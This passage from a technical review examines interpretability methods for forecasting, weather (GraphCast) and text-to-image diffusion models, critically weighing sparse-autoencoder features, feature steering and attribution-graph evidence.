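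A weak response isn't always a fault, because the reference forecaster is built for series that follow a straight line and the network isn't. In many real series, a rise doesn't continue. When Yang and colleagues added trends to real data, the response depended on the dataset. With the strongest trend, it was 0.89 on electricity data and −0.62 on transformer readings.

The third measurement asks whether changing the activations directly can produce the correct response. With $J$ as the Jacobian of the forecast with respect to a layer's activations, Yang and colleagues look for the smallest edit $v$ that does so:

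$$\min_v\ \lVert Jv-\Delta y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$$

This worked in all 63 cases, with a median response of 1.00. The paper attributes the weak natural responses to a mismatch of directions. Changing the input moved the activations almost at right angles to the required edit, and 99.6 percent of the movement (in squared length) had no first-order effect on the forecast.

That figure is weak evidence because the forecast has only 16 values, so $J$ ignores all but at most 16 directions. If the edited activations contained 4,000 numbers, a random change would also have 99.6 percent of its squared length in the ignored directions. The edits are not specific to the parameter either. When the researchers shuffled the target responses between inputs, the edits were equally simple in 51 of the 63 cases. Successful editing therefore shows that changing this layer can steer the forecast,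 but not that the layer contains a control for the slope.

None of this tests Mishra's claim about abrupt changes. Yang and colleagues left level shifts out of the response comparison because they had no reliable reference for them, and they studied Chronos-2 instead of the original model.

### Thirty series and one forecast

A retailer ordering stock wants to know why the forecast for one item is high. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, addressed this question for a convolutional network trained on 174,685 series from the same grocery data that Lim and colleagues used. The method starts from a neutral input and adds the real values one group at a time, such as the recent trend or the promotions. Each group is credited with the change in the forecast when it is added, so the contributions always sum to the difference between the actual forecast and the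 forecast for the neutral input.

The shares depend on the order, as with the two bidders in the auction, and Kechyn acknowledges this. This method uses one fixed order rather than averaging over all orders as Shapley values do.

To check faithfulness, Kechyn ran deletion and insertion tests on 30 randomly chosen series, comparing inputs ordered by attribution with inputs in random order.

| Test | Average advantage over random order | Standard deviation across series | p-value |
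|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero if the true average over all series were zero. The low values are good evidence that the attributions beat a random order on average across the retailer's series, but they don't measure how reliable any one explanation is. Ten times as many series with the same spread would make the p-values far smaller without making any single explanation more reliable.

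The standard deviation is more relevant to a single forecast. If the advantages follow a bell curve, the average for deletion is probably between 0.13 and 0.31, but the value for the next series could plausibly be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.72. Random order would beat the attribution for almost one series in five on the deletion test and more than one in four on the insertion test. Kechyn limits the claim to the population and warns that individual series can differ substantially from the average.

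Random order is also a weak baseline, since ranking the most recent days first might beat it too, without any analysis of the network. And the test may have used a different method from the one behind the explanation the retailer would see. It ranks individual inputs using SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, with a random background sample, whereas the grouped explanation needs no such sample. If so, the result supports the SHAP ranking, but the size of each group's contribution remains untested.

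Averages can also mislead about individual series. Kechyn compared the size of attributions on days with and without a promotion for 40 series. The median ratio was 1.02, and only about a fifth of the series had a ratio above 2, but the mean was 2.70, which by itself would suggest that the network relies heavily on promotions.

A retailer can check a single forecast by running the deletion test on that series alone, comparing the attributed order with several hundred random orders and a most-recent-first order. If the attributed order changes the forecast faster than nearly all of the others, the ranking is informative for that item. To check the amounts, the retailer can remove each group from the full input and compare the drop in the forecast with the group's attributed contribution. A large difference would mean the group's share depends on the order in which the method revealed it.

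## Features inside the weather model GraphCast

Researchers can map a weather model's internal features and overlay them on maps of the actual weather. They can also test whether its forecasts obey physical laws, as they should, which isn't possible with sales forecasts. Most of the work on such features concerns GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model.

### How GraphCast makes a forecast

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained GraphCast, a network with 36.7 million weights, on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model. The network takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, on a grid of 1,038,240 points. At each point, each state has 227 numbers: five surface variables, such as air temperature at 2 metres, and six others, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 pressure levels.

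An encoder transfers this information to a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe, each with a vector of 512 numbers. Sixteen layers then update the vectors by passing messages between connected nodes:

$$v_i^{\,l+1}=v_i^{\,l}+g^{\,l}\Big(v_i^{\,l},\ \sum_j m_{ji}^{\,l}\Big)$$

Here $v_i^{\,l}$ is the vector of node $i$ after layer $l$, $m_{ji}^{\,l}$ is the message from node $j$, and $g^{\,l}$ is a small network. To build the mesh, the designers started from a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces and split every triangle into four, six times. They kept the connections from all the coarser meshes, so some nodes have long connections that carry information far across the globe in a single layer.

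A decoder turns the final vectors into the predicted change at every grid point over the next six hours. For a ten-day forecast, the model runs 40 times, feeding each output back in as the next input. This takes less than a minute. The forecasts beat the leading conventional system on 90 percent of 1,380 accuracy measures.

### A feature that follows cyclones

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on the node vectors after layer 8. They used 40 years of weather at six-hour intervals, which gave 2.39 billion vectors. The dictionary has 4,096 features, of which at most 32 can be active at any node. All nodes share the dictionary, so each feature has one value per node at any moment, and these values form a map.

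To look for a cyclone feature, they used weather maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. For each feature, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts from the feature's value at a node whether the node lies inside a cyclone. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged nodes that are in a cyclone) and recall $R$ (the share of cyclone nodes that the feature flags):

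$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The feature that best matched cyclones, number 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48 on the years 2019 to 2021, while the best single unit scored 0.01. A feature would score 0.48 if, for example, it flagged 30 nodes and 12 of them were among the 20 that a cyclone covered, giving a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.6. Feature 3243 was active in all the major ocean basins where cyclones form, and it followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida.

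The comparison probably exaggerates the feature's advantage. For every node in a cyclone there were about 10,000 outside one, so a detector that finds every cyclone node but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would score only 0.02. A unit that is always slightly active easily makes such errors, whereas a sparse feature is exactly zero at most nodes. The comparison also doesn't show that an autoencoder was necessary, because a regression on all 512 numbers might find a cyclone direction too.

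Results were weaker for other weather patterns. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, the best single unit scored 0.30, higher than the best feature of one autoencoder. For blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure system diverts other weather, no feature scored above 0.1.

### Sea ice and the mesh

One feature rose and fell with the extent of Arctic sea ice, and another with the extent of Antarctic sea ice. Sea ice is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers it, though they stress that they have shown only correlation.

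GraphCast receives the time of year, the latitude, a map of land and sea, and the air temperature at 2 metres. Air over ice is usually much colder than air over open water, so a feature for very cold air over the sea would track sea ice almost as well as a feature for the ice itself. Comparing years with unusually high and low sea ice would at least show whether a feature that tracks the ice responds to more than the time of year.

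Other features follow the pattern of the mesh regardless of the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call them spurious and potentially undesirable. Gu and Last (2026) used the same autoencoder in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* to test what these features do. They shifted the whole atmosphere east or west by five different angles and found six features that stayed at the same nodes after every shift. Setting one of the six to zero throughout a 48-hour forecast raised the error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale accuracy, by 1.5 metres, or 19 percent. Removing an ordinary feature with similar coverage made almost no difference.

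Many of the other mesh features had smaller effects, but the result shows that a feature can strongly affect the forecast without corresponding to anything in the atmosphere. Researchers who examined only the features they could name after weather patterns would miss such a feature.

### Strengthening Hurricane Ida

MacMillan and Ouellette next changed the cyclone feature and observed the forecast. Let $\hat v_i$ be the autoencoder's reconstruction of the vector at node $i$, $\alpha_i$ the activation of the cyclone feature there, and $w$ its direction in the dictionary. They multiplied $\alpha_i$ by $1+\gamma$ and then added back the part of the vector that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct:

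$$\tilde v_i=\underbrace{\hat v_i+\gamma\,\alpha_i w}_{\text{feature scaled}}+\underbrace{(v_i-\hat v_i)}_{\text{reconstruction error}}=v_i+\gamma\,\alpha_i w$$

The edit therefore changes only the cyclone feature, and with $\gamma=0$ the model produces its ordinary forecast. This avoids the problem in Mishra's study of Chronos, where the imperfect reconstruction probably caused most of the measured effect.

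They started a forecast on 28 August 2021, as Ida began to intensify rapidly, and applied the same $\gamma$ at layer 8 in each of the 40 steps. They tried seven values from −0.5 to 0.5. Higher values produced stronger winds and lower pressure at the centre of the storm. For every value except the highest, the storm kept roughly its usual path and died out after reaching land. Other cyclones responded similarly.

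At $\gamma=0.5$, the storm grew without limit and became unphysical. One likely reason is that each step amplifies a storm that earlier steps have already strengthened. If each step passed on its whole increase, a factor of 1.1 per step would compound to 45 over 40 steps, and a factor of 1.5 to 11 million. GraphCast evidently damps small increases, since the storm developed normally at $\gamma=0.1$.

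### Checking the altered storms against physical laws

MacMillan and Ouellette checked the altered forecasts against three physical relations, because a stronger storm may be unrealistic. These relations are only conditions that any realistic state of the atmosphere must approximately meet, whereas the known equations in the Lorenz study gave the correct derivatives of the forecast.

*Mass continuity* requires that air flowing into a region horizontally leaves it vertically. *Hydrostatic balance* requires that pressure decreases with height at a rate set by the weight of the air. Both held approximately in the altered forecasts, except under the strongest edits. ERA5 itself satisfies hydrostatic balance only approximately, so a small departure from it doesn't indicate a fault in the model.

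The third relation, *gradient wind balance*, is specific to rotating storms. The pressure difference pulls air towards the centre, while the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force from the Earth's rotation pull it outwards:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{v^2}{r}+fv$$

In this equation, $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the centre, $v$ the speed of the wind around it, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ a constant that depends on latitude. At 30 degrees north and 100 km from the centre, the pressure surface must rise by 1.9 metres per kilometre to balance a wind of 40 metres per second, and by 2.3 metres per kilometre to balance a wind of 44 metres per second. A 10 percent increase in wind requires a 19 percent steeper slope, so an edit that scaled up the whole storm by the same percentage would break the balance. For moderate values of $\gamma$,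 the wind speed calculated from the pressure field closely matched the forecast wind speed.

GraphCast thus turned the edit into a plausible stronger storm, but MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the test may measure the model's ability to repair itself rather than the effect of the feature. Researchers have observed *self-repair* in language models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), they disabled one attention layer, and another layer increased its effect to compensate.

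GraphCast has many opportunities for self-repair, because eight more layers and the decoder follow each edit, and later forecast steps process the result again. Lam and colleagues trained all of these parts to reproduce ERA5, in which wind and pressure nearly balance. Editing a feature that represents only rotation might therefore produce a balanced storm just as well as editing one that represents the full structure of a cyclone.

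A control experiment could help settle this. Researchers could push the activations equally far along random directions, or along unrelated features, and run the same three checks. If those forecasts were just as balanced, the balance would come from the rest of the network.

### Correcting forecasts that are too weak

GraphCast tends to underestimate how far the central pressure of a rapidly strengthening cyclone will fall. Gu and Last tried to correct this in seven such storms by scaling either a feature associated with convection or one associated with rotation near the surface. They scaled only the part of the feature's activation that exceeded its usual level on days without a storm.

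Removing that part reduced the predicted deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection features and 3.0 hPa for the rotation features. Doing the same to comparison features that were active about as often worldwide reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa. This control is weak because the comparison features were only about 2 percent as active as the convection features inside the storms, which left almost nothing to remove.

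Amplifying the two features brought the predicted central pressure closer to ERA5, but for convection the improvement depended on hindsight. The table gives the median error over the seven storms.

| Correction | Best scaling chosen for each storm afterwards | Scaling chosen from the other six storms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 to 6.5 hPa | 6.4 to 6.5 hPa |
| Convection feature | 2.4 hPa | 7.4 hPa |
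| Rotation feature | 2.5 hPa | 2.5 hPa |
| Adding the average error of the other six forecasts | not applicable | 2.3 hPa |

Gu and Last's headline figure, a median error reduction of 51 percent, comes from scaling the convection feature by the best factor for each storm. A forecaster would not know that factor in advance. When the factor was chosen from other storms, amplifying convection made the median forecast worse. Scaling the rotation feature by 3 for every storm still improved forecasts, so it is a more reliable control on intensity.

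GraphCast underestimated all seven storms, so any edit that deepened them by a suitable amount would have reduced the error. Neither result therefore shows that GraphCast underestimates convection or rotation in particular. Adding the average past error to the forecast worked slightly better and required no knowledge of the network. ERA5 is also an imperfect standard, because its lowest pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements.

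### An untrained network as a control

A feature that follows the weather could just reflect patterns in the input, which would reach layer 8 even in an untrained network. To check this, MacMillan and Ouellette trained a second autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, so a seasonal cycle in a feature is not evidence that the network learned anything. The same caution applies to the sea-ice features, at least until someone has looked for their counterparts in the random network.

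MacMillan and Ouellette also mapped the 20 most active features of each network and compared them by eye. The trained network's features looked much more like weather patterns, while the random network's mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. Scoring the random network's features on cyclones would give a number to compare with 0.48. That score could be well above zero, since wind and pressure are inputs.

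Results from language models show why a number is needed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders fitted to random networks often scored about as well as those fitted to trained ones, both on reconstruction and on how well an automatic procedure could explain their features.

### Training the autoencoder five times

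The cyclone feature could also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders for each of GraphCast's 16 layers, with the same settings but different starting weights. They compared the features with 205 cyclones at 2,115 time steps in 2018 and 2019.

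Their F1 measures the overlap between the nodes where a feature is active and the area of strong wind around each storm, so it is not exactly comparable with MacMillan and Ouellette's. At layer 8, the best feature's median F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five runs. In the first run, the best feature scored 0.512, well ahead of the runner-up's 0.203. In another run, the lead was only 0.027, so calling the top feature "the" cyclone feature would have been arbitrary.

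Feature numbers are also arbitrary. The runner-up in the first run was number 1710, which in MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary is the feature that tracks Arctic sea ice.

Liu and colleagues report that the individual features changed from run to run but their overall organisation recurred. In every run, several features related to a storm's position, and some of these also matched the shape of its pressure field. They measure how widely a relation is shared using an effective number of features, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total score. For the four features that best matched position, this number ranged from 3.1 to 3.9 for position and from 1.2 to 2.9 for pressure. With four features it can only lie between 1 and 4, so the range for pressure is wide, and the pressure results were only loosely consistent across runs.

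It is also unclear how different the five best features are. Liu and colleagues did not match features between runs, so the best ones could be nearly the same direction, numbered differently. Measuring the angles between them would test this, and scaling each one in a forecast of the same hurricane would show whether they also have the same effect on the forecast.

### What a feature's name can claim

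Feature 3243, a direction in one dictionary for layer 8, is active mainly where there are cyclones, and increasing it makes the predicted storm stronger. This doesn't show that GraphCast has a single internal variable for cyclones, and a larger dictionary might not have such a feature at all. MacMillan and Ouellette got their best cyclone scores with dictionaries of 2,048 or 4,096 features, and they suspect that larger ones split cyclones into regional types.

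In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied dictionaries for language models and found that only 30 percent of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 reappeared when they changed the random starting weights. The TopK type, which all the GraphCast studies here use, was less stable than an older type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

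Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features have little effect individually, but together they lie in subspaces that recur. Two autoencoders can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, much as a map can use north and east or northeast and southeast. In such cases, labeling the plane is safer than labeling either direction.

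Even a stable feature may be slightly mislabelled. In GraphCast's first seven layers, Liu and colleagues' best features matched a storm's current position at least as well as its position six hours later. From layer 8 onwards, the best features matched the later position better, so a feature labelled "cyclone here" may mean "cyclone here in six hours".

Researchers have only begun to look for such features in other weather models. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) found that the internal states of Aurora, a much larger model, group mainly by season and that extreme storms don't form a separate group. But this analysis pooled activations over space, so a storm that covers a small part of the globe may have had little influence on the result. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) provides autoencoders for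 the version of Aurora that forecasts air pollution.

### Decoding a forecast from every layer

A different way to study the layers is to turn their activations back into weather maps. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, use the model's own decoder for this. The decoder expects the vectors of the last layer, and earlier layers encode information differently. For each layer $l$, Beylich and colleagues therefore train a translator, a matrix $W_l$ and a constant $b_l$ that they apply at every node:

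$$\text{forecast from layer } l=\mathrm{dec}\big(W_l\,v^{\,l}+b_l\big)$$

Training makes the translators' output vectors as close as possible to the last layer's vectors. Without translators, the decoded maps showed traces of the mesh and some impossibly large values.

GraphCast's forecast improved with each layer. Early layers made broad corrections, and later ones added finer detail. In one example, the corrections to the height of the 500 hPa surface shrank to roughly an eighth of their initial size. Humidity improved most in the last layers. Aurora and a third model, ArchesWeather, also worked from large scales to small ones, despite their different architectures.

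When Beylich and colleagues skipped all 16 layers between GraphCast's encoder and decoder, the squared error for most variables was still only 30 to 70 percent of the error of assuming that the weather stays the same. They conclude that the encoder and decoder do a substantial part of the forecasting themselves. This is possible because the input describes conditions at two moments, from which the encoder can compute how the weather is changing at each place.

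However, some of the skill may come from the translator, which also learns to forecast because its training target is the final state. For example, it could learn to extend the change of the past six hours into the next six from vectors that merely store the two input states, because this operation is linear. Fitting a linear map directly from the input to the forecast would show how much skill this accounts for.

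The translator could also cause part of the progression from large to small scales. Because it is trained on squared error, it tends to predict an average wherever the final state is still uncertain, and averaging blurs small details first. The early forecasts would then look smooth even if the layer already contained finer detail that a linear map can't extract.

Beylich and colleagues used intermediate decoding to measure how far GraphCast's winds departed from the balance between pressure and the Coriolis force. Patterns larger than about 1,000 km were close to balance from the start. For smaller patterns, the departure shrank by about 30 percent across the layers. The later layers may therefore also restore balance after a feature is edited at layer 8, though none of these forecasts included such an edit.

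Simpler tools can suggest directions to test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) look for the direction along which the activations in a chosen region vary most. For a region at the edge of the Sahara, activation along this direction varied with humidity across much of the tropics. They present this finding as preliminary and did not test it by intervention.

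### A nonlinear autoencoder

The autoencoders used on GraphCast apply the same TopK rule to every feature. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) argues that this suits the atmosphere poorly, because some phenomena appear only past a threshold or level off once developed. Cheon's alternative, KAN-SAE, gives each feature its own learned activation curve, like those on the connections of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. The decoder still adds up fixed directions, so only the rule that sets each feature's activation becomes nonlinear.

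Cheon tested the idea on SONNY, a smaller weather model, using dictionaries of 1,024 features.

| | KAN-SAE | Standard autoencoder with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Features in use | 975 | 566 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Distance from best feature to the 2019 European heatwave | 2° | 51° |
| Distance from best feature to Typhoon Mangkhut | 3° | 3° |

The first row is hard to interpret, partly because the criteria differ for whether a feature is in use. A KAN-SAE feature counts if the size of its curve exceeds a cutoff that Cheon chose from the data, while a standard autoencoder's feature usually counts if it is ever active. The standard autoencoder was also trained without the extra term that MacMillan and Ouellette used to revive unused features.

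When Cheon added the heatwave feature's direction to SONNY's activations, the predicted temperature rose by 1.4 degrees on average over Europe and by more than 3 degrees in parts of France and Spain. This supports a causal link between the feature and predicted heat, but not the claim that finding such features requires nonlinear curves. Cheon compared only one dictionary of each kind, and a standard autoencoder with different starting weights might also have found a heatwave feature.

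## Tracing how a text-to-image model forms a picture

The prompt "a cat on a red couch" has countless correct pictures, so researchers can't check a generated picture against a single right answer, as they can check a weather forecast against the weather that followed. A text-to-image diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over several steps, guided by the prompt. Many of these models work on a compressed image, a small grid of vectors called *latents*, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different picture of the same scene.

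In many models, the prompt enters through *cross-attention*. The network computes a query vector $q$ at each place $(x,y)$ in the grid, and a key $u_k$ and a value $v_k$ for each word $k$. Each place then receives a weighted sum of the values:

$$F_k(x,y)=\frac{e^{\,q(x,y)\cdot u_k/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{j}e^{\,q(x,y)\cdot u_j/\sqrt d}},\qquad \text{update}(x,y)=\sum_k F_k(x,y)\,v_k$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. A place whose query matches the key for "cat" receives mostly the value for "cat".

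The network runs up to about 50 times per picture, and each run changes the input to the next. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) contrasts this with older image generators, in which a single internal vector determines the picture. A diffusion model has a separate internal space at every step. There is also no obvious single number to explain, since a user might ask why there is a cat, why it is on the left or why it is ginger.

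In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) rejected the usual attribution methods for Stable Diffusion. Gradient-based methods would have needed a backward pass for every pixel at every step, and perturbing the input was unsuitable because even minor changes produced significantly different images.

### Matching words to regions

Tang and colleagues used the cross-attention weights instead. Their method, DAAM, enlarges every weight map to the size of the image and adds up the maps for each word:

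$$D_k(x,y)=\sum_{\text{steps}}\ \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{heads}}\tilde F_k(x,y)$$

To get a region with a sharp border, they keep the pixels where $D_k$ is at least, say, 40 percent of its maximum.

They tested the regions on 100 generated images in which they had outlined the objects by hand. The score is the area that the region and the outline share, divided by the area that they cover together. A region of 50 pixels that shares 35 with an object of 40 scores 35/55, or 64 percent.

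| Method | Score on 80 common object types | Score on all objects |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 |
| STEGO, trained without outlines | 35.8 | 53.6 |
| DAAM, 40 percent threshold | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on outlines | 78.6 | 71.6 |

DAAM locates objects well for a method that wasn't trained on outlines, though unlike STEGO it is given the prompt, which helps. The test doesn't measure how much a word influenced a region. Once a cat has begun to form, attention to "cat" could follow its shape without affecting it. A large attention weight also doesn't show what the word's value vector contributed, and the same is true of the attention weights in the Temporal Fusion Transformer.

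Tang and colleagues used an intervention to confirm one effect that the maps suggested. Adjectives had high weights far beyond the nouns they described, and when the researchers fixed the layout and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed.

Later tools refine the sum of attention maps. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) selects the attention heads most relevant to a concept, and *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the steps separate so users can compare them.

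### Editing directions in the bottleneck

Stable Diffusion's denoiser is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it. In 2023, Kwon and colleagues found that adding a suitable vector $\Delta h$ to the activations $h$ at the smallest stage, the bottleneck, changes an attribute of the picture, such as whether a face smiles. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Kwon and colleagues showed the space of these activations to be locally linear, so small changes combine roughly by addition.

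Their method changes only half of each denoising step. Let $\epsilon$ be the noise that the network predicts and $a_t$ the share of the clean image's variance left at step $t$. Each step estimates the clean image and then mixes some of the predicted noise back in:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\underbrace{\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}}}_{\text{estimated clean image}}+\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;\epsilon$$

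According to *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), Kwon and colleagues use the edited activations $h+\Delta h$ for the first term and the original activations for the second. This requires running the network twice per step.

*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that editing both terms and rescaling $\Delta h$ gives pictures very similar to those from editing the first term alone. This is probably because the changes to the two terms nearly cancel. If $a$ rises from 0.50 to 0.52, raising $\epsilon$ by 1 changes the first term by −0.72 and the second by +0.69. Editing both terms therefore pushes the picture in the same direction as editing the first alone, but about 25 times more weakly.

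Bottleneck editing is still used, for example to guide artistic style in *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), but it gives an incomplete account of the network. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out that not all information passes through the bottleneck. Researchers also choose a direction because it has the desired effect, which doesn't show that the network uses the same direction when prompted for a smile.

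### Sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo

Sparse autoencoders start from the network's own activations instead of a desired edit. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained them on SDXL Turbo, a U-Net model that needs only one to four steps. They chose the four transformer blocks with the greatest effect on the picture, out of 11, and trained one dictionary of 5,120 features on each block's update to the grid. To test feature $\rho$, they added its direction $f_\rho$ to the update $\Delta D$ within a region drawn by hand:

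$$\Delta D'_{ij}=\Delta D_{ij}+A_{ij}\,f_\rho$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the chosen strength inside the region and zero outside it. They used this tool to form a hypothesis about each block's role, then built a benchmark from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. The model generates both pictures from the same noise. The program locates the pig and the bunny, ranks features by how much their share of the activation differs between the two regions, and transfers the top ones from one picture to the other.

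| Block | Role suggested by editing | How often the benchmark selected its features |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | overall composition | rarely |
| mid.0 | unclear, perhaps abstract content | rarely |
| up.0.0 | local detail | most often for objects, content and pose |
| up.0.1 | colour, texture and style | most often for colour, material, background and style |

The benchmark supports the detail and style roles but not the composition role. This may be because two pictures made from the same noise and nearly the same prompt usually share a composition, so the composition features hardly differ between them and rank low. The counts also measure differences in activation, not effects on the picture.

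Surkov and colleagues scored the edited pictures on similarity to the new prompt and distance from the original picture. SAE features gave a better trade-off than single units in every category except deleting an object, where the object often moved elsewhere instead. SAE features also beat a simple baseline that transfers the blocks' whole updates. However, Surkov and colleagues call this baseline "highly effective", and the SAE results approached it as they transferred more features. The main advantage of SAE features is therefore that a user can transfer fewer of them.

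### Sparse autoencoders on FLUX

Newer generators replace the U-Net with a transformer. FLUX.1, which has 12 billion weights, starts with 19 "double-stream" blocks that process image and text with separate weights. In these blocks, image and text exchange information only through a joint attention layer. The next 38 blocks process both together.

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, found that an ordinary SAE fails on this model. A few directions held most of the variance in the activations, and more than 99 percent of the features never became useful. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance reduced the share of these dead features to below 30 percent.

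Each feature was scored by prompting a language model to describe it from the images that activated it most, then prompting a language model to judge from that description whether a new image belonged. SAE features generally scored higher than single units. Shabalin and colleagues warn that such a score may reward simple properties like colour, and Heap and colleagues' results on random networks raise the same concern.

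Adding a feature often had the expected effect, but only with a related prompt. An anime feature changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. Adding features at every step caused visible artefacts, so the researchers stopped adding them after five of the seven steps.

### DifFRACT: a graph of features leading to a target

These dictionaries describe activations at one point in the network but don't show how one feature leads to another. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace those connections in FLUX.1[schnell], a version that makes a picture in four steps. They adapt a method for language models, the subject of the next section.

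The method uses *transcoders*. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts the output of an MLP from its input:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{predicted output}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The input $\tilde x$ is the MLP's input after an adjustment that depends on the denoising step. Without this adjustment, the text transcoders had about twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks. When they swapped all 32 into the model at once, pictures kept their composition and style but differed in fine detail.

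Tracing uses a *local replacement model*, built for one prompt and one denoising step. It contains the transcoders and adds back each transcoder's error as a constant. It fixes the attention weights and the normalisation layers' scaling factors at the values they take on this input. On this input, the replacement model gives the same output as the original, apart from rounding. If the set of active features stays fixed, everything in it is linear.

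The scalar target is the input $h^*$ to one feature's ReLU at one position, for example a feature that is active on red regions. Because the replacement model is linear, $h^*$ splits exactly into contributions:

$$h^*-b^*=\sum_{\text{sources}}A_{\text{source}},\qquad A_{\text{feature}}=z\cdot w$$

The constant $b^*$ collects the bias terms, $z$ is the source feature's activation, and $w$ measures how strongly the feature's direction affects the target through the fixed network. For example, if the prompt is "a white stop sign" and $h^*-b^*$ is 10, a text feature for red objects, active on "stop sign", might have $z=4$ and $w=2$ and so contribute 8. A feature for "white" might contribute −3, the prompt and the noise together 1, and the transcoder errors 4.

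One backward pass gives all the contributions to one target. Each source feature also has sources, so the program repeats the calculation for the most influential ones, up to 1,000 passes. This takes about 40 minutes per graph. For targets in the image stream, a typical graph has about 10,000 nodes. At most 1,000 of them are features the program has traced back. The rest are error nodes, which stand for transcoder errors and untraced features, and input nodes, with separate nodes for each position. Summing over positions reduces the graph to about 900 nodes.

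Pruning reduces this to about 310. It first rescales the absolute contributions into each node so that they sum to one, then ranks nodes by the total strength of all their paths to the target. If source A supplies 10 percent of the target directly and 50 percent of B, which supplies 40 percent of the target, then A's influence is $0.1+0.5\times0.4=0.3$. In each stream, the program keeps the features and inputs that account for 80 percent of the influence. It always keeps the error nodes, so the graph still shows how much remains unexplained.

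On average, the features in the pruned graph account for 84 percent of $h^*-b^*$ for text-stream targets but only 46 percent for image-stream targets, where error nodes account for another 30 percent. A graph for "red" in the picture therefore leaves about half of its target unexplained by named features.

### Checking the graphs in the original model

Conservation holds in the replacement model by construction, so Mazur and colleagues tested the graphs on the original FLUX.1[schnell]. From each graph they took the 30 features with the most influence on the others, switched them off one at a time, and measured the change in the other 29. They compared the ranking of these changes with the ranking the graph predicts.

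| Target stream | Graphs | Mean rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 51 | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Text | 35 | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 |

The agreement is substantial. As in the GraphCast edits, each intervention changes only the feature itself. Mazur and colleagues caution that the 86 targets "are not an independent sample". They come from the case studies, for which the team inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. The team did not hand-pick the pairs within each graph, but a graph for a randomly chosen feature might predict less well.

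The comparison uses absolute values, so it also doesn't test whether the signs of the graph's connections are correct. This matters for the claim that some features suppress others. In the graph for a cat feature, a text feature active on the word "dog" had many negative connections. On prompts asking for a dog, suppressing the dog features produced a cat in 1 of 36 pictures, and inverting the supposed cat suppressor produced no cats. Doing both, at lower strengths, produced a cat in 13. The result supports the negative sign, but because the strengths also changed, it doesn't isolate the suppressor's effect.

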